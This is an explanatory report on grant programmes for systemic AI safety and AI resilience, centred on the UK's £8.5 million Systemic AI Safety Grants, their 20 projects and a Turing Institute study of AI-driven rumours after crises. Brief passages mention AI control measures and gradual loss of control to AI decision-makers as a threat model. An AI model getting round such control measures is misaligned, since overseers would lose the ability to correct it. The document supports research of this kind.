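# Funding programmes for research on systemic AI safety and society's resilience to AI

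## What systemic AI safety and AI resilience mean, and how research on them is funded

Systemic AI safety is research on the risks that arise when people use AI in particular sectors and across society, and on ways to reduce those risks outside the AI model. AI resilience is a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harms that AI causes or enables. Funders do not all define these terms the same way. Since 2024, governments, AI companies and charitable foundations have set up grant programmes for research on both. A grant for a single project can be as small as £50,000, while the largest pledges run to billions of dollars.

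### Looking beyond the model

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, studies how safe advanced AI systems are. It began by testing models, the trained programs behind products such as chatbots. On 22 May 2024 it announced a grant programme with a wider aim. The institute said in its official notice, *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), that its work so far had dealt with how people might misuse models and how models might do damage by accident, but that the risk to society also depends on the systems and infrastructure in which a model operates. Computer Weekly reported that Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, presented the programme as the second phase of her plan, now that the government had its tests for models in place.

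When applications opened on 15 October 2024, the AI Security Institute defined systemic AI safety as a field that studies and reduces the wider social risks of AI deployment, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". It wanted to know what could go wrong when schools, hospitals and banks built frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) into their work, and what might happen when many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) interacted outside the laboratory. Solutions could include new technology, guidelines, monitoring, information sharing or new ways of governing.

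Model safety is work on the behaviour of an AI model itself, such as its truthfulness, reliability and alignment with human intent. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) distinguished it from systemic safety in its answers to applicants' questions in *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. AISI wrote that model safety tries to make the models safer, for example by measuring their harmful abilities and developing technical fixes, while systemic safety prepares societies and their key infrastructure for the models' effects.

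To protect a hospital from cyber-attacks, a model-safety team would test how many hacking tasks an AI model can complete, then look for ways to stop it from helping attackers, perhaps by training it to refuse or by filtering what users send it. A systemic-safety team would instead study the hospital's network. It would look for machines that run old software, trace how far an intruder could get from one infected laptop, and find out how long the wards could work without electronic records. Its findings would apply to hospitals with similar networks, whichever AI model an attacker used and even if they used none, while the model-safety team's findings would apply only to the model it tested. AISI drew this contrast for critical infrastructure in general, and it counted defenders' use of AI as part of systemic safety.

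The same distinction applies to work on faked pictures. The sample proposals in Grants Online's *UK Government Announces £8.5 Million in Funding for AI Safety Research (UK)* include a project to slow the spread of these images by intervening on the platforms that carry them, without changing the models that make them.

### Adaptation and resilience

AISI's definition drew on an earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The paper separates measures that change which AI systems exist and who can get them from adaptation, which takes both as given and reduces the resulting harm. It describes harm as arising in stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. Adaptation can act on the last three. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, defence prevents that use from causing initial harm, and remedy limits the wider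 impact. In one example, criminals use a language model to write emails that trick a firm's staff into giving up access to its computers. The firm can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train people to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones (remedy). Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation is needed because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so the number of developers grows until no government could sensibly police them all. They add that safeguards inside models also fail, because some developers leave them out and small teams can cheaply strip them from models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) they can download. They call a society resilient if it can repeatedly assess the risks, find and weigh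 possible responses, carry them out and measure whether they worked. They do not endorse any particular measure in their examples.

The last step, measuring, may be the hardest. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI often contributes to harm in indirect and diffuse ways, far more so than smoking or climate change. The same difficulty arises in measuring whether a grant programme has made a country more resilient.

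The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a later international review of the evidence on AI risks, keeps the idea but divides resilience measures into four groups by function: resist, absorb, recover and adapt. A hospital, for example, resists a cyberattack by fixing its software and separating its networks. It absorbs one by keeping the wards open with paper records and backup power, recovers by restoring its files, and adapts by replacing the equipment that let the intruder in. The report uses "adapt" more narrowly than Bernardi and colleagues' paper, where adaptation covers all of these measures.

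*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, uses the same scheme and cites Bernardi and colleagues for the view that resilience needs many disciplines at once. Its contributors want AI systems that specialise in defence, a public better able to recognise scams and propaganda, and institutions that recover faster from disruption. They acknowledge that it is difficult to prepare for incidents nobody has seen yet. Their most concrete example is cyber security after Mythos, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. They argue that coping with the threats of the coming months is practice for the next generation of models.

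### Where funders draw the line

AISI's call treated systemic safety and model safety as separate but related fields. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a large stake in the company behind ChatGPT, treats model safety as part of resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the 2026 essay that set out the foundation's plans, Wojciech Zaremba names four areas of work, including AI model safety. He explains that the early OpenAI team believed a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, which the foundation now regards as one part of a larger job.

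The paper that AISI cited gives some support to this wider use. One of Bernardi and colleagues' three worked examples is a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, and the defences they list against it include heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish, which is model safety by any ordinary definition. The boundary with model safety is clear for a hospital network or a faked photograph, where the harm comes from a person using a tool, but less clear when the model's own behaviour is the danger.

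The two funders also classify work on jobs differently. AISI named changes in the labour market as a suitable topic for its systemic grants. Zaremba describes the economic effects of AI as part of the resilience agenda in the broad sense, but the foundation runs that work as a separate programme because of its size.

| Subject of the research | AISI's systemic grants call (2024) | OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme (2026) |
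|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is truthful and follows human intent | Outside | Inside |
| Protection of critical systems from AI-assisted attack | Inside | Inside |
| AI in education and young people's learning | Inside | Inside |
| AI's effects on jobs | Inside | Outside, in a programme of its own |

So one funder's total for "AI resilience" and another's total for "systemic AI safety" may only partly overlap. AISI's systemic grants paid for a labour-market study, which is a kind of work that the foundation's resilience figure excludes. The foundation's figure also includes spending on alignment, which AISI's systemic grants do not cover.

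The totals are also hard to break down. AISI's later Challenge Fund covers safeguards, control (ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it tries to), alignment and societal resilience, according to ResearchConnect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, so its overall budget gives little indication of how much goes to societal resilience. The OpenAI Foundation's largest pledge, $25 billion, covers both resilience and medical research, and Zaremba doesn't say how it is divided. He also mentions more than $1 billion over the following year, across several programmes.

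Joint funds add a risk of counting money twice. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* is a model-safety fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. Its backers include the institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several foundations. Adding the fund's awards to its backers' total spending on AI safety would count some of the same money twice.

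Climate finance is easier to divide by purpose than AI funding. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation, and the rest presumably goes to cutting emissions. For AI, the best available method is to sort the projects in published grant lists one at a time.

### Types of funding

The programmes hand out money in several ways, and the way matters for what a funder can later claim to have achieved.

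- A seed grant is a small, short grant that tests whether an idea deserves more money. AISI's first 20 systemic grants were of this kind, worth up to £200,000 each, as it announced in the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The call, reproduced in C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, set the term at 12 months. AISI expected the results to guide larger grants in a second phase.
- A challenge fund invites proposals on problems that the funder has chosen. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project under AISI's Challenge Fund, and asks applicants for research that would not happen without the money.
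- A prize rewards a result. The funder publishes a goal and pays whoever reaches it or comes closest, which leaves the competitors to bear the cost of failed attempts.
- An unrestricted grant is money the recipient may spend as it sees fit. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million in this form to 163 American nonprofits in October 2026, as it reported in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The recipients are exploring uses of AI in community services, the arts and local journalism, and may choose any company's tools or none.
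- An invited grant goes to a recipient whom the funder has approached, with no open competition. This saves months and suits a field with few qualified teams, but outsiders cannot tell who else might have done the work.
- In-kind funding is support in the form of model credits, computing time, access or staff help. Researchers in the Alignment Project can get cloud computing and advice from AISI's own alignment team on top of their cash.

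In-kind support is the hardest of these to add up. In September 2026 OpenAI (the company, not the foundation) committed $1 billion to people who defend essential services from cyber-attacks. The package, described in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, consists of subsidised access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships. Recipients can't use model credits for other needs, such as a hospital network engineer's salary. The value of such a package also depends a good deal on the seller's accounting, because the company sets the full price from which it calculates the discount.

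### Promised money and paid money

A commitment is money a funder has promised, and a disbursement is money it has paid out. Press releases usually report commitments, which researchers cannot spend until the funder pays them out.

The OpenAI Foundation, for example, can look generous or stingy depending on which figure is cited. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing obtained by The New York Times and excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation awarded about $41 million that year. Its giving then sped up. A Chinese news item of 4 December 2026, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, reports that it had approved $1 billion in commitments over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. These sums cover all of the foundation's causes,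 including medicine.

Public funding goes through similar stages on a smaller scale. The British government announced £8.5 million for systemic safety research in May 2024. The AI Security Institute (AISI) first chose 20 projects, with grants capped at £200,000 each. These total £4 million at most, which left more than half of the announced sum for other uses. Payment comes later still. AISI's Challenge Fund pays researchers monthly in arrears, after they report progress against agreed milestones. AISI adopted monthly payments after hearing from potential applicants. Under the earlier terms, teams would have been paid only once their projects were finished, which a small charity could hardly afford.

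### The programmes by date

Two of the funders were active before the British announcement. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and foundations finance together, dates from October 2023, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving had already supported work on AI for years under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The others followed in this order:

- May 2024: the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants
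- November 2024: the Canadian AI Safety Institute and its research programme
- March 2025: AISI's Challenge Fund
- July 2025: the Alignment Project
- October 2025: Humanity AI
- 2026: the OpenAI Foundation's AI Resilience programme
- September 2026: OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders
- October 2026: the OpenAI Foundation's second People-First AI Fund grants

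## The UK Systemic AI Safety Grants and how 20 projects were chosen

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, announced the £8.5 million programme at the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* named Christopher Summerfield, a research director at AISI, and Shahar Avin, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and was joining AISI on secondment, to lead the programme. Summerfield hoped for "a huge body of ideas" on how to adapt infrastructure to a world full of AI.

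AISI called the awards "fast grants" but took almost five months to open the competition. After Labour won the general election in July 2024, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the programme and its budget but gave a different reason for it. Donelan had wanted to make AI safe across society. Kyle, quoted in the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, said his focus was on speeding up the country's adoption of AI, and that the grants would help by increasing public trust in the technology. Both ministers' announcements gave deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) and cyber-attacks as examples of the risks to study.

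The call opened on 15 October 2024. The government set aside £4 million for the first phase, enough for 20 year-long seed grants at the maximum of £200,000 each, and kept the other £4.5 million for later phases.

AISI ran the competition with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, which funds businesses. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public funder of research. UKRI's council for economic and social research was not a named partner, which may have affected who heard about the call and who reviewed the proposals. In May the government had also listed The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a delivery partner, but the October announcement omits it without explanation. A Turing team later won one of the grants.

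### What AISI asked for

In the first phase, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) wanted to gain an initial understanding of the risks of using frontier AI in key sectors, enlarge the community of researchers working on them, and find some promising countermeasures to promote in later phases. It told applicants that it also hoped to fund groups it knew little about or had underestimated. It would judge the phase mainly by whether the projects pointed to good subjects for larger grants and whether the grantees and others came to share an understanding of the field, neither of which required a project to have made anyone safer by the end of its 12 months.

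Applicants had to think two to five years ahead, roughly to the period from late 2026 to late 2029. In the AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, AISI gave five developments that applicants could assume:

- More sectors of the economy would take up AI.
- Models would become able to act on a user's behalf.
- Generated sound and video would improve.
- Models might adapt to each user's tastes and beliefs.
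- Models would deal with one another more often.

These forecasts were cautious, and AISI said it was less interested in highly advanced abilities that might take much longer to arrive. This discouraged proposals about superintelligent machines and favoured ones about hospitals and telephone networks. Some forecasts came true early. Adel Bibi, an Oxford researcher who won one of the grants, said in the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience* that many companies were already using AI agents at scale.

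The call was open to any topic within the definition of systemic safety, and AISI used examples to guide applicants. One example used misinformation to show the boundary with model safety. Retraining a model to give more accurate answers would be out of scope, but building people's trust in legitimate digital content would be in scope, even if AI output stayed unreliable.

AISI then published 15 sample topics. Ten covered sectors, including education, finance, law, transport and the emergency services. The other five cut across sectors: tools to monitor how society uses AI, markets that put a price on AI risks, infrastructure for AI agents, governance tools, and the dangers of relying on AI too much or too little. For agents, AISI suggested giving each one an identifier, logging its actions, and testing theories of how agents might collude. For finance, it suggested that insurers could reward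 firms for being resilient if somebody worked out how to price the risk. AISI told applicants it was sure other important problems existed and that they should propose them.

A model problem statement also showed the kind of reasoning AISI wanted. Its topic was how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI for legal and medical information. According to the statement, chatbots that give such advice are spreading and a bad answer can seriously harm one person, but nobody knows what happens when a whole profession relies on the same tools. Existing tests measure how well a model answers medical or legal questions, but not how often doctors and lawyers use the answers or whether they check them. Its final claim is that the same data are missing in most other critical sectors. An applicant who followed this pattern would start from a weakness in an institution, identify the missing evidence,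 and say who else could use it.

By publishing examples, AISI could influence what people proposed without excluding ideas it hadn't thought of. But applicants tend to write what they think the funder wants to read, so a portfolio that resembles the examples is weak evidence that the examples were the right priorities.

### Who could apply and on what terms

A project's leader had to work for a British organisation. The organisation could be a university or other body already registered for UKRI funding, or a non-academic organisation that could lawfully take a government subsidy and offered a research environment "of international standing". Independent researchers could not apply. Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other, but universities could submit any number.

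Researchers abroad could join as co-leads and receive up to 30% of the money (£60,000 of a full grant) through the British partner, but they could not take over the project if the British leader left. Two of the 20 winning teams include foreign organisations: McGill University and the AI institute Mila, both in Montreal, and Queensland University of Technology in Australia.

The terms were strict for such small grants. Grantees had to report every quarter on their spending and progress, attend regular meetings with AISI and each other, and write a final report. UKRI could suspend payments if the reports were late or poor, and it would not cover overspending. It would extend a project only in exceptional circumstances under equality law, which is hard on universities because a team that needs three months to hire a researcher loses a quarter of its project. Grantees could keep the rights to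 what they invented, but they had to make every reasonable effort to publish their findings and release any software under an open-source licence.

### From 300 applications to 20

The AI Safety Institute (AISI)'s *Systemic Safety Grants* set out a quick timetable. Applicants had six weeks to apply, until 26 November 2024. Reviewers would finish the first sift by mid-December, an expert panel would meet in early January, and projects would start on 5 February 2025. To save effort, AISI asked for only an approximate budget at first. Shortlisted teams had until 9 January to send a detailed budget, information about their partners, and the material UKRI needed for its background checks.

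More than 300 applications came in, from universities, businesses and non-profit organisations. The AI Security Institute published the numbers at each later stage, from which the success rates follow:

| Stage | Who decided | Applications remaining | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received | | Over 300 | |
| Sift | More than 150 external reviewers | 82 | About 27% at most |
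| Panel and final selection | An expert panel advised, then AISI chose | 20 | 24% |
| Whole competition | | 20 of over 300 | Under 7% |

UKRI found reviewers partly through a survey open to anyone in research, industry or the voluntary sector. According to UKRI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* (2024), they would score applications between 28 November and noon on 5 December, spending about three hours each. If 150 people did so, that is 450 hours in total, or about an hour and a half per application. If three people read each application, each had about half an hour for it. That may be enough to reject a weak proposal, but it is not much time to rank good ones from fields as different as law and telecommunications.

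AISI and UKRI seem to have expected this problem. They told applicants that they might use partial randomisation at the sift, so that chance would help decide which applications went forward. Funders who do this usually draw lots among proposals with similar scores, because they think small differences between reviewers' marks mean little. AISI's account of the awards doesn't mention a draw, so it is unclear whether chance affected the shortlist of 82.

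Siân John, chief technology officer of the cyber-security company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC, chaired the expert panel that judged the shortlisted proposals on merit and potential impact. AISI then made the final selection. It had told applicants it would base this choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives.

A funder has good reason to make the final choice itself after a panel has scored the proposals. A panel that scores proposals one at a time may rank five hospital projects highest, and a funder that follows the scores must then fund all five. AISI could instead fund the best two and spend the remaining money on projects about courts and telephone networks. It could also avoid duplicating its own staff's work, or favour projects whose results government departments could use. But the same freedom would let AISI reject a strong proposal because it was awkward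 for ministers, and outsiders could not tell. Nothing in the published record suggests that this happened.

The awards announcement doesn't include the panel's scores or name any member except the chair. More importantly, it doesn't give the number of proposals the panel recommended. Without that number, we can't tell whether AISI mostly approved the panel's choices, as it would have with about 20 recommendations, or did most of the choosing itself, as it would have with 50. The announcement also omits the size of each grant. King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) puts that university's two awards at "up to £400,000", but that is simply the maximum for two grants.

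AISI published the list under its new name, so after 14 February 2025. King's publicised its awards on 9 May.

### The 20 projects

AISI grouped the projects into seven themes but did not say which project belonged to which theme. Most can be matched from their descriptions. The table lists each project's likely theme and also classifies it by what it mainly studies: a sector, people at work, information, infrastructure, or the behaviour of AI agents and similar systems.

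| Project | First-named lead and organisations | AISI theme | Mainly studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, an AI guide to investment strategies | Alexander Serb, University of Edinburgh | High-stakes domains | A sector (finance) |
| CLIO, oversight of language models in clinics | Haris Shuaib, Newtons Tree | High-stakes domains | A sector (health) |
| AI agents in judicial decisions | John Keers, Ulster University | High-stakes domains | A sector (law) |
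| SAFEHAZ, AI in high-hazard environments | Martin Thomson, Health and Safety Executive, with Emlyn Square | High-stakes domains | A sector (hazardous industry) |
| Synthetic data in the development of self-driving vehicles | Qian Lu, Coventry University | High-stakes domains | A sector (transport) |
| Safety of AI in the public sector | Brian Sheil, University of Cambridge, with Anglia Ruskin University | Workers | A sector (government) |
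| Skills for people who work with autonomous vessels | Caitlin Bentley, King's College London, with Seabot Maritime and Frontier Robotics | Workers | People at work |
| WAIS, how workplaces can counter systemic risks | Gina Neff, Queen Mary University of London | Workers | People at work |
| AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents | Alexander Babuta, The Alan Turing Institute | Misinformation | Information |
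| AI agents that assess whether information is true | Michael Bronstein, University of Oxford, with McGill University and Mila | Misinformation | Information |
| PRIV-LOC, models that work out where a photograph was taken | Shoaib Ehsan, University of Southampton, with University College London and Queensland University of Technology | Privacy | Information |
| WearAI, AI in wearable devices | Mark McGill, University of Glasgow, with University of Edinburgh | Privacy | Information |
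| C3Infer, confidential computing for AI | Marios Kogias, Imperial College London | AI infrastructure | Infrastructure |
| Investigating and learning from AI incidents | Carl Macrae, University of Nottingham | High-stakes domains | Infrastructure |
| Safety of agents that operate a computer | Adel Bibi, University of Oxford | AI infrastructure | Agents and systems |
| Cooperation among agents in telecoms | Syed A. R. Zaidi, University of Leeds | AI infrastructure | Agents and systems |
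| Agents in competitive and cooperative games | Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, University of Edinburgh | Interacting agents | Agents and systems |
| Cooperation among generative agents | Yali Du, King's College London | Interacting agents | Agents and systems |
| AI and hard choices | Nick Hawes, University of Oxford | AI decisions | Agents and systems |
| BRA(AI)N, resilience and accountability | Farhana Ferdousi Liza, University of East Anglia, with University of Sussex Business School | High-stakes domains (by elimination) | Unclear from the title |

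By this count, six projects study a sector, five study the behaviour of AI agents and systems, four study information, two study infrastructure, two study people at work, and one is unclear. Some could be classified differently. The Leeds project is about agents, but in a network that other industries depend on. AISI describes the work on the public sector as a study of local government decisions and groups it with the projects on workers. The Nottingham project, which designs a way of investigating accidents, fits only loosely under infrastructure.

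The sector projects are closest to the call's original idea, and AISI hoped they would help regulators and practitioners respond when AI fails. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, leads one of them, SAFEHAZ, through its research centre.

The two projects on people at work focus on the staff who will have to supervise the machines. Bentley's team at King's is studying ships and underwater robots. Operators who once did a job at sea may now watch several AI agents do it from shore, and may lose the skills they need to step in during an emergency. The team is working with a training company and a robot maker to design simulated challenges that keep experienced operators in practice, and training routes for newcomers without decades at sea. Neff's project at Queen Mary includes training for union workers in the risks of AI.

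Two of the information projects are about falsehoods and two are about privacy. The Turing team is studying how people could use synthetic content to worsen unrest during a crisis, and the group from Oxford, McGill and Mila is building tools that help users decide what to believe. The projects on wearable devices and photograph location deal with AI that reveals too much about people, which can happen even when the model is accurate.

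Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects, and Oxford alone leads three. The Health and Safety Executive, the Turing Institute and a company lead the others. AISI had asked for teams that brought together universities, industry and civil society. A few companies appear as partners, but the list of organisations includes no trade union or campaign group. AISI hasn't published who applied, so readers can't tell whether any such groups did.

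Several of the sample topics have no obviously matching project. None of the titles refers to biosecurity, insurance, food, water or the emergency services, and the main link to energy is Bentley's project, whose robots inspect offshore wind farms. AISI says the portfolio covers education, but no title mentions it, except possibly that of the BRA(AI)N project, which is unclear.

The gap in cyber security is more surprising, because the AI Security Institute had used the protection of critical infrastructure from cyber-attack to explain what systemic safety meant, and both ministers' announcements mentioned such attacks. The projects that AISI lists under security protect AI models, agents and the data passed to them. None appears to study how a power grid or a hospital network would withstand an attacker who uses AI. AISI may not have received good proposals, or it may have preferred to fund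 such work elsewhere.

### How well the projects fit the definition

Most of the projects fit AISI's definition of systemic safety because they go beyond the model and aim to protect the institutions and infrastructure that use AI. The main doubtful cases are C3Infer and the projects on agents and systems, because they seem closer to the design of AI systems than to society's defences. AEGIS may also be doubtful, since its title suggests a tool for investors more than a study of what AI could do to financial markets.

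*AI and Hard Choices* is the hardest project to defend on the call's own terms. Hawes, a roboticist, and Ruth Chang, a philosopher, start from the idea that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good, as with a choice between two careers. Hawes says that people increasingly ask AI for help with life-changing decisions, and that current systems are not built to deal with the nuances. The project is building decision-support AI that recognises hard choices and helps people work through them according to their own priorities. AISI describes this as an improvement to decision theory that would make AI's choices safer and "more aligned". But AISI had ruled out retraining a model to be more truthful, and building one to handle choices better looks like the same sort of work. The best defence is probably that AISI had also asked about overreliance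 on AI, which includes people handing their decisions to a chatbot.

Bibi's project is less clear-cut. His team is developing ways to test agents that send emails, book travel and make bank payments, to find where attackers could get in, and eventually to certify agents as safe. AISI already tested models, but a certificate could also be useful outside the laboratory, because a bank could require one before letting an agent access customers' accounts.

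The case is stronger for the projects on interacting agents. AISI had asked in the call how agents might behave when they met "in the wild", which researchers can't find out by testing a single model. Du gives the example of two driverless cars that want to turn into the same road from opposite sides. If both yield too readily, they wait for each other and stop the traffic. If both are designed only to get their passenger there quickly, they crash. Each car might pass a safety test on its own, because the failure appears only when they meet. Du plans to measure how often the generative models now on the market cooperate with or exploit one another, and to turn the results into a safety benchmark. The weakness is that agents that cooperate in a simple game may not do so in a telecoms network with real customers, so the Edinburgh and King's results would need a further study before an operator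 could rely on them. The Leeds project starts from such a network, so the gap between its research and real use is smaller.

C3Infer meets one part of the definition more easily than the other. Suppose a hospital wants to run patient records through an AI service on a rented server. Confidential computing seals off part of the machine so that not even the server's owner can read the data. *Compartmentalized, Confidential, and Certified AI Inference*, from the Imperial team, describes work on systems made of several such sealed parts, with controls on which parts may communicate and a way to verify those controls. This is a safer way to deliver an AI service, which a hospital might well need, and it isn't model safety because it doesn't change the model. But the work would also have fit in an ordinary computer security programme, which makes it harder to argue that it needed a fund for systemic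 safety.

AISI had reasons to accept such a mixture. In late 2024 nobody knew which weaknesses in society would matter most, and the programme's stated purpose was to collect ideas and find researchers AISI didn't already know. Grants were £200,000 or less, so a wrong guess cost little. A narrower call would have required AISI to assume which weaknesses mattered most, which was the question the first phase was meant to explore. The mixture also makes practical sense, because a hospital or a bank can protect itself only if engineers have built the tools it needs.

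AISI's own description of the programme also widened. Once the projects were under way, it listed among the programme's objectives creating methods that ensure "AI systems operate safely and predictably at scale". That objective covers Bibi's agents and perhaps even *AI and Hard Choices*, but it was not among the three aims AISI had set for the first phase in October.

The wide range of subjects made it harder for AISI to meet its measures of success. AISI wanted the grantees to form a shared understanding of the field, but a philosopher who studies choice, a designer of secure processors and a trainer of ships' operators share little vocabulary at first. AISI also wanted to learn which subjects deserved larger grants. With one project on clinics and one on courts, it would struggle to tell whether a poor result was due to the subject or the team.

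## What the 20 UK projects have produced

The best-documented findings from the Systemic AI Safety Grants are in a February 2026 report by a team at The Alan Turing Institute on false information after riots, terrorist attacks and outbreaks of war. The team published it about a year after AISI had planned for projects to start. The leaders of PRIV-LOC, the project on photograph location, have also published detailed measurements, though it is unconfirmed whether the grant paid for them. Both teams report more about the threat than about which remedies work, and no regulator, hospital, employer or government body is known to have acted on either study.

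### How AI feeds rumours after an attack

The Turing team asked how AI helps false information cause harm in the hours and days after a violent event, and what the British authorities should do about it. In *Meta Oversight Board*, Stockwell (2025) told the panel reviewing Meta's content decisions that his centre at the Turing was studying the subject under AISI's programme and would report in early 2026. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare* attributes the report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, to Sam Stockwell, Ardi Janjeva and Broderick McDonald.

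The team reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and ran a simulated security incident involving AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The team identified at least 15 major crises around the world between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI played some part in spreading falsehoods.

*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes three points at which AI can do damage. First, somebody uses it to make a fake picture, song or article. Automated news sites and networks of bots (accounts run by software) then spread the material. Finally, people ask a chatbot what has happened, and the chatbot repeats the fake as news.

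The first two stages were visible after the murder of three girls in Southport, in north-west England, in July 2024. Officials released little information about the suspect, and a website called Channel3Now published a false name for him. Rumours spread that he was a Muslim immigrant. Extremist groups used the rumours to organise protests, and rioters attacked migrant communities and injured police officers. Within 24 hours of the murders, people were also sharing what appeared to be AI-made songs and cartoons, some of which called for violence against Muslims.

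The table lists six of the events that Stockwell described in his article and his submission to the Oversight Board. Grok is the chatbot built into the social network X.

| Event | What people did with AI, or what AI tools got wrong | Reported reach or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Southport murders and riots, 2024 | An automated news site gave a false name for the suspect; users shared xenophobic AI songs and images | Days of rioting, of which AI's share is unknown |
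| India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | A deepfake showed Pakistan's prime minister conceding defeat; Grok mistook old film of a Sudanese airport for a strike on a Pakistani airbase | Fear of escalation, but no documented effect on the fighting |
| Car-ramming at Liverpool FC's victory parade, 2025 | Fake accounts speculated about the driver | 40% of the claims that he was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from such accounts |
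| Israel–Iran conflict, June 2025 | Both sides shared fake or AI-altered scenes of the war | Over 6 million views for one image posted by Iran's supreme leader |
| Shooting of Charlie Kirk in the US, September 2025 | Users "sharpened" blurry FBI photographs with tools that changed the suspect's face and shirt; Grok named the wrong person as the killer | An uninvolved person publicly accused |
| Bondi Beach attack in Australia, December 2025 | A pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake of a survivor apparently staging his injuries | Over 10 million views |

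Grok's mistakes come from the way chatbots answer questions about recent events. A chatbot is trained on material collected before its release, so it has no information about an attack that happened an hour ago. To answer a question about one, it searches the web, where the most prominent material may be rumours and viral fakes, and it presents what it finds as confidently as established fact. During the Israel–Iran conflict, Grok's answers to users described AI-made videos of missile strikes on Israeli cities as genuine while residents of those cities were trying to work out where they would be safe.

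Chatbots also mistake real videos for fakes. Grok did this with a Metropolitan Police video of a protest in Britain, and its false claim drew two million views, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. People who use a chatbot to check a video may therefore end up worse informed than if they had waited for the news.

The people behind the fakes have different motives. In the Israel–Iran conflict, most of the AI content exaggerated one side's military strength, and some came from senior government officials. Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-made version of the bombing of Tehran's Evin prison that showed a precise strike on the gates, although the real attack killed civilians. After the Liverpool incident, the people running the fake accounts seemed to want attention they could turn into advertising income. McDonald told MIT Sloan Management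 Review Middle East that many producers of such material live in low-wage countries and care little about the politics of the places they write about. A rule that cut off their advertising income might put these producers out of business, but it would not stop government officials from posting fakes.

### Did AI make the crises worse?

The Turing team has shown that AI-made falsehoods now appear in many crises, but it is much harder to show that they changed what people did. All of the 15 events involved AI, and without a comparison group of crises that didn't, we can't tell whether events involving AI turn more violent than others. AI content is also so common online that some of it would probably appear after any major attack.

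Southport is the most important case for British policy, and it shows how hard it is to establish AI's role. Anybody could have typed the false name without AI. The team found evidence that Channel3Now's owners set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income, and that the site used AI to repackage articles. AI therefore probably helped to publish the rumour and made it look more like real news, but this evidence doesn't show that AI invented the name or that the rumour would have failed to spread without it. A parliamentary inquiry emphasised the lack of facts about the suspect, which left a "vacuum" for misinformation to fill. If the inquiry is right, the quickest remedy may be for the police to release more information sooner, which requires no AI policy.

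Stockwell also cites other researchers' finding that, during the riots, xenophobic AI material with violent themes was three times more likely to be viewed than material made without AI. (His submission dates the Southport murders to September 2024, but they happened in July.) The finding is the closest to a measured effect, but it has more than one possible explanation. AI may have made the posts more striking, or the accounts that used it may have had more followers or posted more extreme messages, which would have been viewed just as often with an ordinary photograph.

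His centre's research on elections is also a reason for caution. Stockwell told the Newseria news agency, as reported in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, that AI tools produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation around the European elections, and that there was no evidence so far of AI directly influencing a result. Crises may well be different, because voters have weeks to hear a correction, while a crowd outside a mosque may act within hours, before journalists have verified anything. This argument is plausible and is probably the best reason to study crises separately, but nobody has yet tested it with data on how people behaved.

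### What the Turing team recommended

The recommendations are addressed to four groups:

- The government should write a crisis plan specifically for AI-driven falsehoods. It would set indicators to monitor, thresholds at which officials must step in, and procedures for exchanging data with AI companies. The government should also give schools, universities and the public advice on checking facts.
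- Ofcom, the communications regulator, should look at how advertising money rewards AI-made falsehoods. The team wanted this to be part of a consultation on fraudulent advertising planned for summer 2026.
- AI companies should make their chatbots display a warning, when a user asks about an incident that is still unfolding, that the answer may be unreliable.
- The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, should create new channels through which its members can tell one another about threats.

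The chatbot warning would be cheap and would directly address Grok's mistakes, but people get used to warnings and stop reading them. The advertising proposal follows from the Southport and Liverpool evidence and would also cover falsehoods written by people.

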